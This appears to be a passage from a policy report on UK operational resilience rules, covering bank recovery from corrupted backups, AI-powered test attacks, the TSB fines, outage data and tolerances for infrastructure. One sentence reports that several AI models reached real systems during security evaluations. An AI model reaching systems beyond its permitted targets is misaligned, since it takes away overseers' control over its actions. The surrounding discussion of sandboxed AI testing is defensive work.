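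They then need a backup from before the alterations began. Restoring the newest copy loses the least data, but that copy is the most likely to be corrupt. If the bank keeps 32 nightly copies, and every copy made after the first alteration contains it, staff can start by testing a copy from the middle of the period. The result shows whether the alterations began before or after that copy was made. Each test halves the number of candidates, so five tests are enough to find the last clean copy. This works only if staff can recognise a corrupt copy and the copies go back far enough. A bank that copies its ledger every fifteen minutes but deletes the copies after a week has no clean backup if the intruder started nine days ago.

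The third stage is a "bare metal" rebuild on new or completely wiped machines. An intruder may have hidden tools in the operating system, the administrators' accounts or the backup software, so restoring the whole system could bring the intruder back. Engineers therefore install programs from trusted sources and take only data from the backup. They work in an isolated environment, with new passwords and no connection to the old network.

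The bank must then reconcile its records by re-entering every genuine transaction made since the clean copy and resolving any differences from other firms' records. Breeden and Mackinnon expected market infrastructures to be the main source of clean data, and urged firms to write automatic reconciliation tools before they need them. If the attack also hits the infrastructure, firms need another source.

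Finally, the bank reconnects to the payment network and to other firms. Its engineers do not control this stage, because the other firms must first be satisfied that the bank is safe. The retail bank's plan allows two hours for reconnection. If its counterparties took ten hours longer, the last payment would leave at hour 32 instead of hour 22, even if the bank's own work had gone perfectly.

### When the backups are wrong

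The table below shows the hour at which each of these stages ends for the retail bank, whose payments stop at midnight on its busiest payday. The figures are illustrative. In the middle column, the intruder has been altering the ledger for nine days. In the right-hand column, the intruder is also still on the network the engineers are using and attacks again when the bank reconnects.

| Stage | Bank's plan | Altered backups | Altered backups, intruder still present |
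|---|---|---|---|
| Discover the outage and decide to rebuild | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Internal network and log-ins | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Restore the latest ledger and check balances | 11 | 11, check fails | 11, check fails |
| Find the last clean copy (five one-hour trials) | – | 16 | 16 |
| Restore that copy | – | 22 | 22 |
| Re-enter nine days of transactions | – | 28 | 28 |
| Payment software and fraud check | 14 | 31 | 31 |
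| Link to the payment network | 16 | 33 | 33, ledger corrupted again |
| Repeat the rebuild on isolated machines | – | – | 47 |
| Send the waiting payments | 22 | 39 | 53 |

The altered backups alone extend the outage to 39 hours, 15 hours past the 24-hour limit that protects the bank's customers. The intruder's return adds another 14 hours, which takes the outage past the 42-hour limit that protects the bank itself. If isolation added two hours to the first rebuild, rebuilding in isolation from the start would have ended the outage at hour 41, within the bank's own limit by one hour, but an engineer who is already late will be tempted to skip that step.

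Most of the delay comes from not knowing which copy is clean. If the bank had restored each night's backup on isolated machines and compared it with the payment network's records, it would probably have noticed the intruder eight days earlier. If the alterations had begun only on the last day, staff would already know which copy to use. They could restore it by hour 11, re-enter one day of transactions by hour 12, and send the last payment at hour 23.

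A stand-in facility limits the harm when recovery is still too slow. Suppose the bank has a small separate system that can start at hour 6 and send 50,000 payments an hour. By hour 12, it has sent the 300,000 most important of the 900,000 payments due, such as wages and house purchases. The other 600,000 still miss the tolerance if the ledger is corrupt. But even if the full service takes 53 hours to return, the bank avoids most of the harm that led it to choose 24 hours, such as small firms failing to pay their staff.

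The facility has to make these payments without a ledger it can trust. If the payments average £1,500, the bank sends £450 million without being sure that the accounts hold enough money. If half of one per cent of the payments come from accounts that don't, and the bank never recovers them, it loses £2.25 million. That is a reasonable price, about the same as the compensation it expected to pay after a 12-hour outage. The loss could be far larger if the intruder had changed the payee details and the facility had copied them, so the facility needs its own list of payees, which staff update slowly and check separately. The facility should also run different software from the main system, or an AI attacker could use the same flaw against both.

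### AI systems as testers

The abilities that make AI models dangerous to banks also make them cheap testers, and *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026) adds that the models can speed up attack detection and response. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, a bank could attack a copy of its own network 30 times for about $5,000.

Repeating an attack is valuable because a single failed attempt proves little. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking in on each attempt, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time, and a bank that stopped there might think it was safe. Thirty attempts will all fail only about 4% of the time. Even then, the results apply only to that model and budget, and a better model may appear within months.

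CBEST would have to change to make use of this. Its testers imitate attackers whom threat intelligence has identified, a method that would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. CBEST could add AI testers with no assigned identity or motive and let them look for any route to an important service. Testing on live systems is riskier with AI than with people, though, because several models reached real systems during security evaluations this summer. Regulators should start with isolated copies and allow live tests only with software that strictly limits which tools and targets the model can use. The Bank of England's article *Frontier AI* discusses how to engineer such software, called a "harness", and its use in cyber defence.

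AI testers could be most useful in recovery rehearsals, where current tests are weakest. A model could play the intruder, attacking systems as soon as engineers bring them back online. It could also help staff estimate how many false records they have missed. Suppose a model secretly plants 50 false balances in a copy of the ledger, and staff find 45 of them, along with 180 errors that the real intruder left. They have found 90% of the planted errors, so the intruder probably left about 200, of which about 20 remain. The estimate assumes that the real errors are no harder to find than the planted ones, but a skilled intruder would hide them better, so the bank should treat 20 as a minimum.

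Firms also need to test more often now that they have less time to patch. UK regulators stressed again in November that this time is shrinking, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). But AI saves much more work in staging a test attack than in rebuilding systems. If 20 engineers each spend 40 hours on a full rebuild rehearsal, twelve rehearsals a year take 9,600 hours, about what six people work in a year. A bank might reasonably run AI test attacks every week, restore its backups automatically every night, and rehearse a full rebuild twice a year.

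Firms' tests cannot show whether the authorities would cope. Business Quarter reports that the Bank is preparing an exercise on simultaneous cyber incidents, which should help. One standing arrangement already coordinates the industry's response in a crisis, and another links the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury. If an AI system attacked five firms in one afternoon, officials would have to work out whether they faced one incident or five, decide which firm the scarce experts should help first, and give the public a consistent message. The exercise would be more realistic if some of the reports officials received were wrong, since firms under attack often misjudge what has happened.

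### How far to trust the results

The Bank of England's stress tests are voluntary. Baudino explains that system-wide tests tend to depend on cooperation, partly because firms may know better than the authorities how to contain a new technical problem. The Bank has had no difficulty finding volunteers, and it plans to invite every systemically important firm in rotation. Voluntary tests could still overstate how well prepared firms are if the least prepared stayed away. Alternatives to voluntary testing are practical, since the ECB tested nearly every bank it supervises directly and Denmark required its systemically important firms to take part in the 2023 test.

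The authorities publish only general themes because details could help attackers. The Bank of England kept the detailed findings of its 2022 CBEST tests in an unpublished appendix to its *Letter from the Bank, PRA, and FCA ‘2022 CBEST thematic findings’*. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to hide which firm has which weakness, but not to hide every number. For example, the Bank could report that six of ten unnamed firms would have made their critical payments on time, and an attacker would learn almost nothing. Without such a figure, the public cannot tell whether the financial system meets the one limit the FPC has set for it.

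The tests also have no pass mark. Authorities regard them as exploratory because the method is only a few years old, no single measure can summarise the result, and nobody has yet defined what a whole system must achieve. The ESRB expected most of the evidence to be descriptive and the overall verdict to require judgement. Firms may also admit more problems when failure carries no penalty. The approach has been useful, as the 2022 test led the FPC to change its guidance on delaying payments. But it is harder to defend as a permanent arrangement, because a test cannot show whether firms meet a tolerance unless it applies that tolerance as a pass mark.

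Live tests of recovery are rare because they are dangerous. Testers cannot corrupt a real bank's ledger, and even switching to a backup may cause an outage. Rehearsals on isolated copies of the real data avoid most of this danger and still produce measured recovery times.

The weakest part of the evidence is that firms often estimate their own recovery times. Baudino warns that firms may tend to report that they meet their recovery targets "by default", and thinks authorities should ideally be able to challenge these reports. A bank that has promised to restore its ledger in six hours, for example, has an incentive to report that it can. Denmark's supervisor reduced this problem in 2023 by setting the length of the outage for firms, which had to assume that their supplier would need about a week to restore the systems. This shows whether a firm could serve its customers for a week without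 its main systems, but not how quickly it could recover them.

The tests seem to affect how much banks spend on cyber security. Baudino cites early findings that banks which had underinvested before the ECB's test increased their spending afterwards by significantly more than others. That is encouraging, though those banks also had the most catching up to do, and higher spending does not necessarily make recovery faster. Supervisors could assess recovery more directly by asking each bank when it last rebuilt an important service from nothing, how many hours that took, and who timed it.

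## Supervision, penalties and the record so far

Asking a bank how long a rebuild takes has little force unless someone at the bank faces consequences for a bad answer. UK rules therefore make the board and a named executive responsible for a firm's tolerances, and regulators can fine both firms and individuals for managing operations badly. The TSB case shows how regulators use these powers after a disaster, but it is much harder to tell whether the powers have made ordinary outages shorter.

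### Who is responsible for a tolerance

Under SS1/21, a firm's board must approve and regularly review the firm's list of important services, its tolerances and its written self-assessment. The PRA expects the board as a whole to know enough to challenge the managers who prepared the documents, though each director need not be a technical expert. The firm's chief operations executive, whom the regulators must approve, has overall responsibility for carrying out the policy. Up to three people can share the role if together they cover all of the firm's operations and technology.

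In the self-assessment, the firm must justify each service and limit it has chosen and name the scenarios in which it would exceed a limit. It must also describe each weakness it has found, say when it will have fixed it and justify that date.

Supervisors use the self-assessment to question the firm. The PRA also sums up its concerns about each bank at a periodic meeting, and in January 2026 it announced plans to hold these meetings every two years, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA Outlines Supervisory Priorities For 2026*. Supervisors can raise a concern at any time, and they should probably not save questions about AI attackers for the scheduled meeting, because those attackers are improving so fast.

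From 18 March 2027, supervisors will also receive more consistent incident reports. Under the PRA's *SS1/26* (2026), firms must report incidents that endanger the firm, its policyholders or UK financial stability. A firm may therefore have to report an outage that stays within its tolerance. Firms will report to all three authorities through a single portal, according to Financial Planning Today. Financial Planning Today also reports that over 40% of the cyber incidents reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party.

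### When a firm misses its limit

Firms must be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios, so exceeding a tolerance does not automatically break the rules. Whether a firm has broken them depends on what caused the outage and how well it had prepared.

Suppose the retail bank takes 39 hours to restore payments, 15 hours over its limit. If the whole country had lost power for a week, the bank could argue that the event was too extreme for the rule to cover. If its systems were ready at hour 20 but its engineers could not yet trust the balances, the PRA would accept a decision to wait. But if an intruder had altered the backups and the bank had no quick way to find a clean copy, it would probably have broken the rule, because many attackers target backups.

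In that last case, the self-assessment becomes evidence. The bank is in a stronger position if it admitted the weakness and its board approved a reasonable repair date, and in a much weaker one if it claimed it could recover in 22 hours when nobody had rehearsed the rebuild. This gives executives a reason to be honest, although it may also tempt lawyers to make the document vague.

Supervisors normally begin by requiring a repair plan with dates. They can also order an independent review at the firm's expense, restrict its business or open an enforcement investigation. To justify a fine, investigators would have to show that the firm should have been able to recover in time, which takes far more work than measuring how long the disruption lasted. They may find it easier to accuse the firm of careless management under broader rules.

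It is unclear whether any firm has paid a penalty solely for missing a tolerance. The TSB fines are not an example, because the bank's failure happened almost four years before the tolerance rules took effect.

### The TSB migration

The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, when TSB still relied on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform run by a Sabadell technology company. The data arrived intact, but the platform began to fail immediately, according to Finextra. The failures disrupted telephone, online and mobile banking and every branch, and affected a large share of TSB's 5.2 million customers. TSB did not return to normal until December.

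TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and its chief executive lost his job. Finextra puts the total cost of repairs and compensation at £366 million.

In December 2022, the regulators announced penalties for TSB of £48.65 million, of which £29.75 million went to the FCA and £18.9 million to the PRA. The Bank of England said the total would have been £69.5 million without a 30% discount for settling. The FCA found that TSB had not organised and controlled the migration adequately or managed the risks of outsourcing. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) sets out breaches of two of its Fundamental Rules, which require firms to act with due skill, care and diligence and to control their affairs responsibly and effectively. The breaches ran from December 2015, more than two years before the migration, to December 2018.

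In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer. He had been responsible for the bank's compliance with the outsourcing rules, and the PRA found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised its technology supplier adequately. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) records a fine of £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. His breach ended on 22 April 2018, the weekend of the migration, so the PRA penalised him for his preparations, not for the months of disruption that followed.

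An impact tolerance would have been awkward to apply to TSB because its services were partly working, and some customers had trouble for a few days while others had trouble for months. If TSB had measured only the time until its app came back, it could have reported a fairly quick recovery, but measuring the share of customers with a working service would have shown a much longer failure. The case therefore supports the additional measures that the FCA has since urged firms to adopt.

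The fines probably did less to deter other banks than the failure itself, which cost TSB more than seven times as much. They also came four years and eight months after the migration. Supervisors can punish negligence after an investigation that slow, but firms cannot learn from it in time what supervisors expect them to do about attackers whose abilities change every few months.

### Outages since 2023

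The best public figures on bank outages come from a request by the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators. In February 2025 it wrote to the heads of nine banks and building societies. It asked how many IT failures had stopped customers using their services, how long these had lasted, how many customers they had affected, what had caused them and how much compensation each firm had paid (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025).

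The nine firms reported at least 158 incidents and 803 hours of outages between January 2023 and February 2025, according to Cyprus Mail (2025). Barclays had the most incidents, with 33 (Global Relay's *Major UK banks had 803 hours of outages*). The reported causes included supplier problems, system changes and faults in the banks' own software.

The average outage lasted about five hours, and the average bank had one roughly every six weeks. Most outages were probably well within the 24-hour limits that several banks had chosen for payments. The average bank also lost about six hours of service every eight weeks, far below the 48 hours that the retail bank in the earlier example allowed itself. A typical bank could have met a cumulative limit of that size in a period without sustained attacks.

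These totals leave out two large incidents in early 2025, both on payday for many people. Barclays had an outage from 31 January to 2 February, and several banks had problems on 28 February. Financial Institutions News' *Bank IT outages of over 800 hours in 2 years* (2025) reports that 56% of online payments failed in the Barclays incident, for which the bank expected to pay between £5 million and £7.5 million in compensation. The BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages* gives a possible bill for Barclays of £12.5 million. The three-day outage may have exceeded the bank's tolerance, but the public cannot check because the rules do not require firms to publish their tolerances.

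Outages continued after the March 2025 deadline. The Amazon failure that October affected customers of Lloyds and Halifax, and the Google failure a year later disrupted Revolut. IBTimes UK's *A Terrifying Experience* claims that bank failures were accelerating into 2026, but offers little evidence. The evidence on cyber incidents is stronger. In October 2026 the FCA received its second-highest monthly number of cyber incident reports in five years, 52% above the previous 18-month peak, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have* (2026).

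### Whether the rules have worked

None of these figures can show whether the rules worked. The Treasury Committee's data end a month before firms had to be able to stay within their tolerances, and there is no matching survey from before 2022. The banks reported their own outages, perhaps using different definitions. The data also count every hour of outage equally, whether a few customers could not log in or nobody could pay.

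Reports of cyber incidents may rise because attackers are more active, firms detect more attacks or firms have become more willing to report them. Attackers also gained much better AI during 2026, so incidents could rise even if the rules had made every firm safer than it would otherwise have been.

Total hours are also the wrong measure for a tolerance, which limits the longest outage. Suppose a bank had nine outages of three hours and one of 60 hours before the rules, and 29 outages of three hours afterwards. The rules would have achieved what regulators wanted by removing the 60-hour outage, but the total would still be 87 hours. Customers might reasonably feel worse off, since they would lose service almost three times as often.

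A better study would compare the share of outages that exceeded each firm's tolerance before and after the deadline. It would also need a comparison group, such as investment firms just too small for the rules to cover, because better technology or more capable attackers could affect all firms. The incident reports that begin in March 2027 will help show trends, but they start two years after the deadline, so researchers would have to reconstruct earlier outages from firms' own records.

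Baudino reports extra spending after the European Central Bank's 2024 stress test. This is more encouraging, but researchers would still need data on recovery times to tell whether the spending shortened outages.

### Weak points in accountability

Customers cannot compare banks by their tolerances, and MPs had to write to nine firms just to learn how many hours of service the firms had lost. The risk of helping attackers justifies some secrecy about test results. It is a weaker reason for hiding whether a bank stayed within its own tolerance during an outage that everyone noticed. Regulators could publish this after each major incident without revealing how the bank's systems work.

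A firm with a well-organised self-assessment may impress its supervisors more than one that has spent the same money on rehearsals. In response, the regulators said in November 2026 that boards should seek assurance that controls work during incidents as well as being well designed. According to Forvis Mazars' *Prudential Regulation Authority Supervisory Priorities 2026*, the PRA also encourages firms to use CBEST and similar simulated attacks. Measured rebuild times would be better evidence that a firm can meet a tolerance.

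Other people bear most of the losses from a bank's outage, and ordinary compensation does little to change that. TSB's redress averaged about £6 per customer, although many received nothing and some much more. Suppose the retail bank could prevent 40-hour outages by buying an isolated backup for £2 million a year. Without it, the bank expects one such outage every ten years, costing it £5 million, or an average of £0.5 million a year. The bank would therefore lose money by buying the backup, however much its customers would gain.

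Fines would change the decision only if the bank expected to pay an average of at least £15 million per outage. If regulators fined firms for one outage in three, each fine would have to be at least £45 million, close to what TSB paid.

If AI attacks made such an outage likely every two years, the bank's own expected loss would rise to £2.5 million a year, and the backup would pay for itself without any fine. Banks can also argue that serious failures are already expensive, since TSB lost £366 million and its chief executive left. That argument is convincing for an eight-month disaster like TSB's, but not for a payday outage that costs a large bank a few million pounds.

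Small firms bear a heavier burden in proportion to their income, and regulators have responded mainly by cutting paperwork. The PRA's *PS7/26* (2026) describes the final reporting policy as significantly less burdensome than the proposed one. Financial Planning Today reports that most firms regulated only by the FCA will be able to complete a short form, and that payment service providers will no longer have to report the same incident twice. These changes don't reduce the cost of an isolated backup, which is likely to be much larger than the cost of completing a form.

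Supervisors need engineers who can tell whether a recovery plan would work, but banks and technology companies want to hire the same people. The regulators hope AI will help. According to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*, the FCA wants to automate more of its supervisory work and intervene faster when it finds a possible problem. The PRA is exploring language models for extracting data and searching documents. These tools should help most with reading self-assessments, which are the part of supervision that firms can most easily game, especially if they use AI to write them. A model could be more useful if it compared each firm's promised recovery times with its incident reports.

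### Applying the rules to AI attacks

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the Treasury Committee argued that the "wait-and-see" approach to AI taken by the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury exposed the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm (summarised in Lewis Silkin, 2026). The committee wanted AI-specific stress tests (reported in Insurance Journal, 2026). It also wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee.

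The Bank rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter from its deputy governor for financial stability. She argued that the PRA had kept its rules flexible and focused on outcomes so that they apply to new technology as it appears, and that firms had welcomed this. She added that an industry taskforce supported by the Bank had published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technology, and that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests.

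Breeden's argument is convincing on tolerances, because a limit on disruption does not need rewriting when attackers adopt AI. But the letter dealt mostly with AI that financial firms use or invest in, and only briefly with attackers. The committee had a similar emphasis, as it wanted stress tests for market shocks caused by automated systems. Six weeks after Breeden wrote, the authorities issued their joint warning about AI attackers. MPA's *Bank of England to stress test AI risk to UK's financial system* reported that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the Bank's plans for testing but remained "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury" over critical third parties. The Treasury designated the first four suppliers that July.

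The authorities have since published a good deal of advice about AI attacks, but no new rule.

| Date | Publication | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2026 | Joint statement on frontier AI by the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | No new expectations |
| 2 September 2026 | FCA observations on AI and cyber resilience | No new rules, guidance or expectations |
| 19 November 2026 | Effective practices on AI and cyber risk | Non-binding, with no consultation |
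| 19 November 2026 | Draft guidance on cyber resilience | Clarifies existing rules; consultation closes on 26 February 2027 |

In the May statement, the authorities told boards to learn enough about frontier AI to set strategy and to reflect the threat in their spending, particularly on old systems their makers no longer support. They asked firms to track the open-source software they use, and to consider insurance and automated defences that can act as fast as an AI attacker. For recovery, the FCA and its partners mostly referred firms to practices that regulators published in October 2025. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that these came mainly from large, complex firms, the most mature of which had added measures such as the value and volume of transactions to their tolerances.

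The September observations came from firms' own accounts of using AI. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that firms were getting better at finding and analysing flaws, and that the results depended on both the model and the controls and processes around it.

The November practices are more specific. Financial News reports that regulators want firms to replace periodic searches for flaws with continuous monitoring, starting with the systems that outsiders can reach. They encourage "hot patching", or installing fixes automatically without interrupting the service. Firms may use AI to find weaknesses but should check its results, because a model can give different answers when it repeats the same assessment. The regulators also want human overseers to be able to change the outcome, and warn that access to advanced AI does not by itself give a firm an effective defence.

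Hot patching would reduce the planned downtime from a flood of urgent fixes. It would not protect a firm from a faulty fix and could spread one faster, as CrowdStrike's automatic update did. A firm that adopts it should therefore install each fix on a few machines first and rehearse removing it.

The advice seems to have focused firms more on keeping attackers out than on recovering from attacks. In the Bank and FCA's survey, 64% of firms said that managing and patching vulnerabilities was the area where frontier AI had most increased management attention. That focus is understandable when attackers mostly exploit old flaws, but a tolerance is a commitment about what happens after a defence fails.

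The draft guidance published the same day covers cyber resilience more broadly. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that it is most relevant to firms that both the PRA and the FCA supervise, such as banks and insurers. Payment firms, e-money firms and investment exchanges should also follow it. Katharine Braddick, the PRA's chief executive, said regulators needed confidence that firms could detect, contain and recover quickly from incidents. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, defended the choice of guidance over regulation, saying "our response shouldn't always be more rules."

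Advice without legal force can still matter in an enforcement case, because investigators could cite it as evidence of what a careful firm would have done, the standard that TSB failed to meet. Baker McKenzie (2026) reads the May statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing rules to frontier AI. After such warnings, a bank that fails in 2027 would also struggle to use the PRA's allowance for rapid technological change by claiming that AI attackers had surprised it.

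The guidance would be more useful if it also settled questions that the tolerance rules leave open, such as whether several outages caused by the same intruder count as one disruption, and how long firms can use "rapid technological change" as an excuse after regulators have warned them about it. Firms have until 26 February to ask regulators to address these questions.

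## Extending the rules to power, water, telecoms and health

Outside finance, British regulators already use several numbers that look like tolerances. Most cover ordinary failures, and few come with a requirement that operators show they could recover from an attack.

### Limits that already exist

| Service | Number | Legal force | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity: enough generation | Supply expected to fall short for three hours a year | Statutory planning standard | Not covered |
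| Electricity: restart after a blackout | 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours, all of it within five days | Licence duty, in full from 31 December 2026 | Covered, since the cause doesn't matter |
| Water: interruptions | Five minutes per property per year (2024–25 target) | Penalties through price controls | Mostly ordinary failure |
| Water: emergency supply | 10 litres per person per day | Government direction | Covered |
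| Telecoms: emergency calls from landlines | One hour during a power cut | Guidance on a binding condition | Covers the power cut only |
| Telecoms: repairs | Compensation after two working days | Voluntary scheme | Mostly ordinary failure |
| Hospitals | No national restoration time | Legal duty to plan for emergencies | Plans cover attacks, without a limit |

Ministers derived the three-hour electricity figure from costs. They estimated that an extra kilowatt of generating capacity cost about £47 a year and that customers valued each lost kilowatt-hour at about £17. If supply falls short for L hours a year, the extra kilowatt prevents losses worth £17 × L. Building more capacity therefore pays until L falls to 47 ÷ 17, or about 2.8 hours, which ministers rounded up to three.

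The result is an average over possible years and does not cap any single shortage. A one-in-ten chance of a 30-hour shortfall counts the same as a certain three-hour one. When financial firms set a tolerance, they ignore probability and ask how long people could cope. The electricity method would also be hard to extend to AI-enabled attacks, since nobody can reliably estimate their yearly probability.

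The restart standard is much closer to a societal tolerance. It binds the National Energy System Operator, the state-owned company that balances Britain's grid, and gives every region a minimum level and a deadline. The region in the earlier scenario would have fallen far short, with only 5% of people connected at hour 24. The longest blackout the standard permits is five days, so an organisation that can run that long without mains electricity has prepared for it. The financial rules make allowances for lost power but lack such a figure.

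Five days is still a long time for a household that depends on electric medical equipment, and up to 40% of a region's demand may go unmet for that long. Engineers reconnected nearly all demand within about 16 hours of the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, but no attacker caused that blackout and the grid's equipment was largely intact. The British standard sets no separate target for a grid with destroyed equipment or an intruder still in its control systems.

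The water target is an average, so a company can meet it even if some homes lose their supply for days. A company with a million properties can lose five million property-minutes a year and still average five minutes per property, so it could leave 1,000 homes without water for 83 hours and meet the target. The emergency duty protects those homes better, because the company has to bring them water while it repairs the pipes. Ten litres is enough for drinking and a little washing, but a single dialysis session uses more than 100.

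Phone companies have the weakest numerical standards. An hour of emergency calls is enough for someone to report a fire during a short power cut, but not for a blackout that lasts into the next day. Hospitals have no time limit for restoring patient records or blood tests. The need for one became clear in June 2024, when criminals attacked a company that ran pathology services for London hospitals, causing months of disruption. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, which explains its planned cyber security law, states that the attack led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death.

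### What the newer laws require

Several critical infrastructure laws written since 2018 require operators to have security controls, report incidents or both, but none sets a time for restoring a service.

| Law | State in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| UK Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 | In force | Proportionate security; reports of significant disruption |
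| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Still in Parliament | Covers more suppliers; reports within 24 and 72 hours |
| EU NIS2 Directive | In force, though many countries adopted it late | Risk management, backups and recovery plans; reports within 24 and 72 hours |
| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Countries had until July 2026 to name critical operators, whose duties begin ten months after they are told | Protection against non-cyber threats such as storms and sabotage; reports within 24 hours |
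| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | In force | Risk management programmes; reports of the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) 2022 | Awaiting its final rule | Reports of incidents within 72 hours and of ransom payments within 24 |

A reporting deadline, unlike a restoration deadline, does not limit how long a service can be down. A water company could report an attack after 20 hours, spend three weeks repairing its systems and still comply fully with the reporting rules. Reports also arrive too late when the tolerance is short. The 12-hour example limit for payments would run out before a 24-hour report was due. The reports are still valuable, because ten of them from ten water companies would reveal a common attack that no single company could see.

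The UK Bill is close to becoming law. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November, and the Lords will consider the Bill again on 7 December. The Bill would extend the 2018 regulations to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and firms that control large amounts of electricity demand, such as car charging. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, such as the London pathology provider, much as the Treasury does in finance. Sewage and food would remain outside the regulations and receive only guidance.

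Ministers could use the Bill to introduce tolerances without another act of Parliament, though they have not proposed this. The Bill would let them add security and resilience requirements through secondary legislation, and set outcomes that regulators must try to achieve. One such outcome could be restoring safe water to every district within 24 hours. Most of the Bill's main duties need secondary legislation and a consultation before they start, so operators would have time to comment on such a limit.

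The US rule has taken longer. Poireault (2026), in *US*, reports that the federal cyber agency, CISA, missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and another target in May 2026. An executive at one security company estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the rule was still under White House review on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

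The closest American equivalent to a tolerance appears in CI Fortify, voluntary guidance that CISA launched in May 2026 for operators who might come under attack during an international conflict. According to TechInformed, an operator identifies its critical customers, sets service delivery targets for them and works out which equipment it needs to meet those targets. The UK financial rules follow nearly the same order. CISA also wants operators to be able to run in isolation for weeks to months.

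CISA's guidance uses much harsher planning assumptions than the financial regulators do. Operators have to assume that phones, internet and suppliers are unreliable and that attackers already have some access to the computers that control machinery. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* adds that they should rehearse replacing components and switching to manual operation. The American Hospital Association (2026) called the guidance excellent and timely.

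The weakness is that operators choose their own targets and nobody has to follow the advice, as ComplexDiscovery notes. CISA has begun checking whether some operators can run in isolation, but Cybersecurity Dive describes these checks as a pilot with participating companies. The operators least able to cope may well choose not to take part.

### Ukraine's grid in 2015

The attack on Ukraine's electricity companies shows why a limit should apply to the service instead of the computers behind it. On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the controls of three regional distributors after months inside their networks. They opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations and cut off roughly 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers, damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, and flooded a call centre so that customers could not report the outage.

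Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power returned within one to six hours, but the control centres were still not working normally more than two months later. The companies would have met a 12-hour limit on lost supply but missed a limit on restoring their computers by months, although customers would hardly have noticed the continuing computer problems.

The attackers worked without modern AI and targeted only three companies. An AI system might attack many more at once, and manual recovery depends on having enough crews. Suppose an attacker opens breakers at 500 substations, 50 crews are available, and each visit takes two hours including the drive. Each crew has ten substations to visit, so the last customers wait 20 hours. To meet a 12-hour limit, the region would need 84 crews. Those crews must also know how to work the equipment by hand, which fewer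 engineers learn as companies automate their substations.

### Differences that make transfer hard

The Ukrainian engineers were lucky that the breakers still worked. In a 2007 test at a US government laboratory, researchers destroyed a large diesel generator by sending commands that connected it to the grid at the wrong moments. A power company can't copy a transformer the way a bank can cheaply copy its ledger, and a large replacement may take more than a year to arrive. Infrastructure operators must therefore be able to stay within their tolerances even when the original system is gone, using spares, mobile generators or a reduced service.

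Customers also have fewer alternatives. A minister told MPs that the UK Bill concerns services with little or no alternative provision, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*. Someone whose bank is down may have a card from another bank, but a household has only one water supply. Hospitals can divert ambulances to their neighbours, but this helps only while those neighbours have spare staff and beds. The London attack hit several hospitals at once because they shared one pathology provider.

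Harm is also harder to reverse than in finance. The FCA's test for intolerable harm depends largely on whether a firm can put things right for customers afterwards. Compensation can do that for many late payments, but not for a patient who dies waiting for a blood transfusion. One limit for a whole hospital would make little sense, because matched blood for an emergency operation may be needed within the hour while a routine test can wait for a week. A health regulator would have to set separate limits for a handful of urgent services and decide which others a hospital should stop first to protect them.

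Penalties also work differently outside finance. A fine on a public hospital takes money from patient care rather than from profits, as it would at a bank, and a hospital that fails a recovery test may have had no budget for a second system. Supervisors would need the power to trigger funding as well as to punish. A water company can raise its bills to pay for such work, but only if its regulator agrees, and the British regulator reviews bills every five years.

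Supervision is also more divided than in finance, where two regulators and the Bank of England cover nearly everything. Twelve regulators implement the UK regulations, and the government concedes that the results have been inconsistent and left some sectors relatively more exposed. If an attack cut off Cardiff's power, water pumps, hospitals and phones, the responsible bodies would include the UK energy department, Ofgem, Ofcom, the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the Welsh ministers. The Bill would at least let the twelve regulators recover their full costs from the organisations they regulate, which should help them hire engineers.

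These sectors also fail together, so operators cannot set sensible limits separately. A water company whose pumps have fuel for a day needs its power back within a day, but under the restart standard it might wait five days.

### How a cross-sector regime could run

Parliament could choose which harms to prevent and an independent body could turn them into limits, as suggested earlier for payments. That body would then have to divide each limit among operators. For example, if it decided that no household should be without safe water for more than 24 hours, even in a five-day blackout, the water system would need a source of power or stored water for every stage of the blackout.

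| Hours without mains power | What keeps water flowing | Who provides it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | Water already in tanks and towers | Water company | Customers, through bills |
| 18–72 | Generators at the main pumping stations, with fuel on site | Water company | Customers, through bills |
| 72–120 | Fuel deliveries from a national reserve | Government | Taxpayers |
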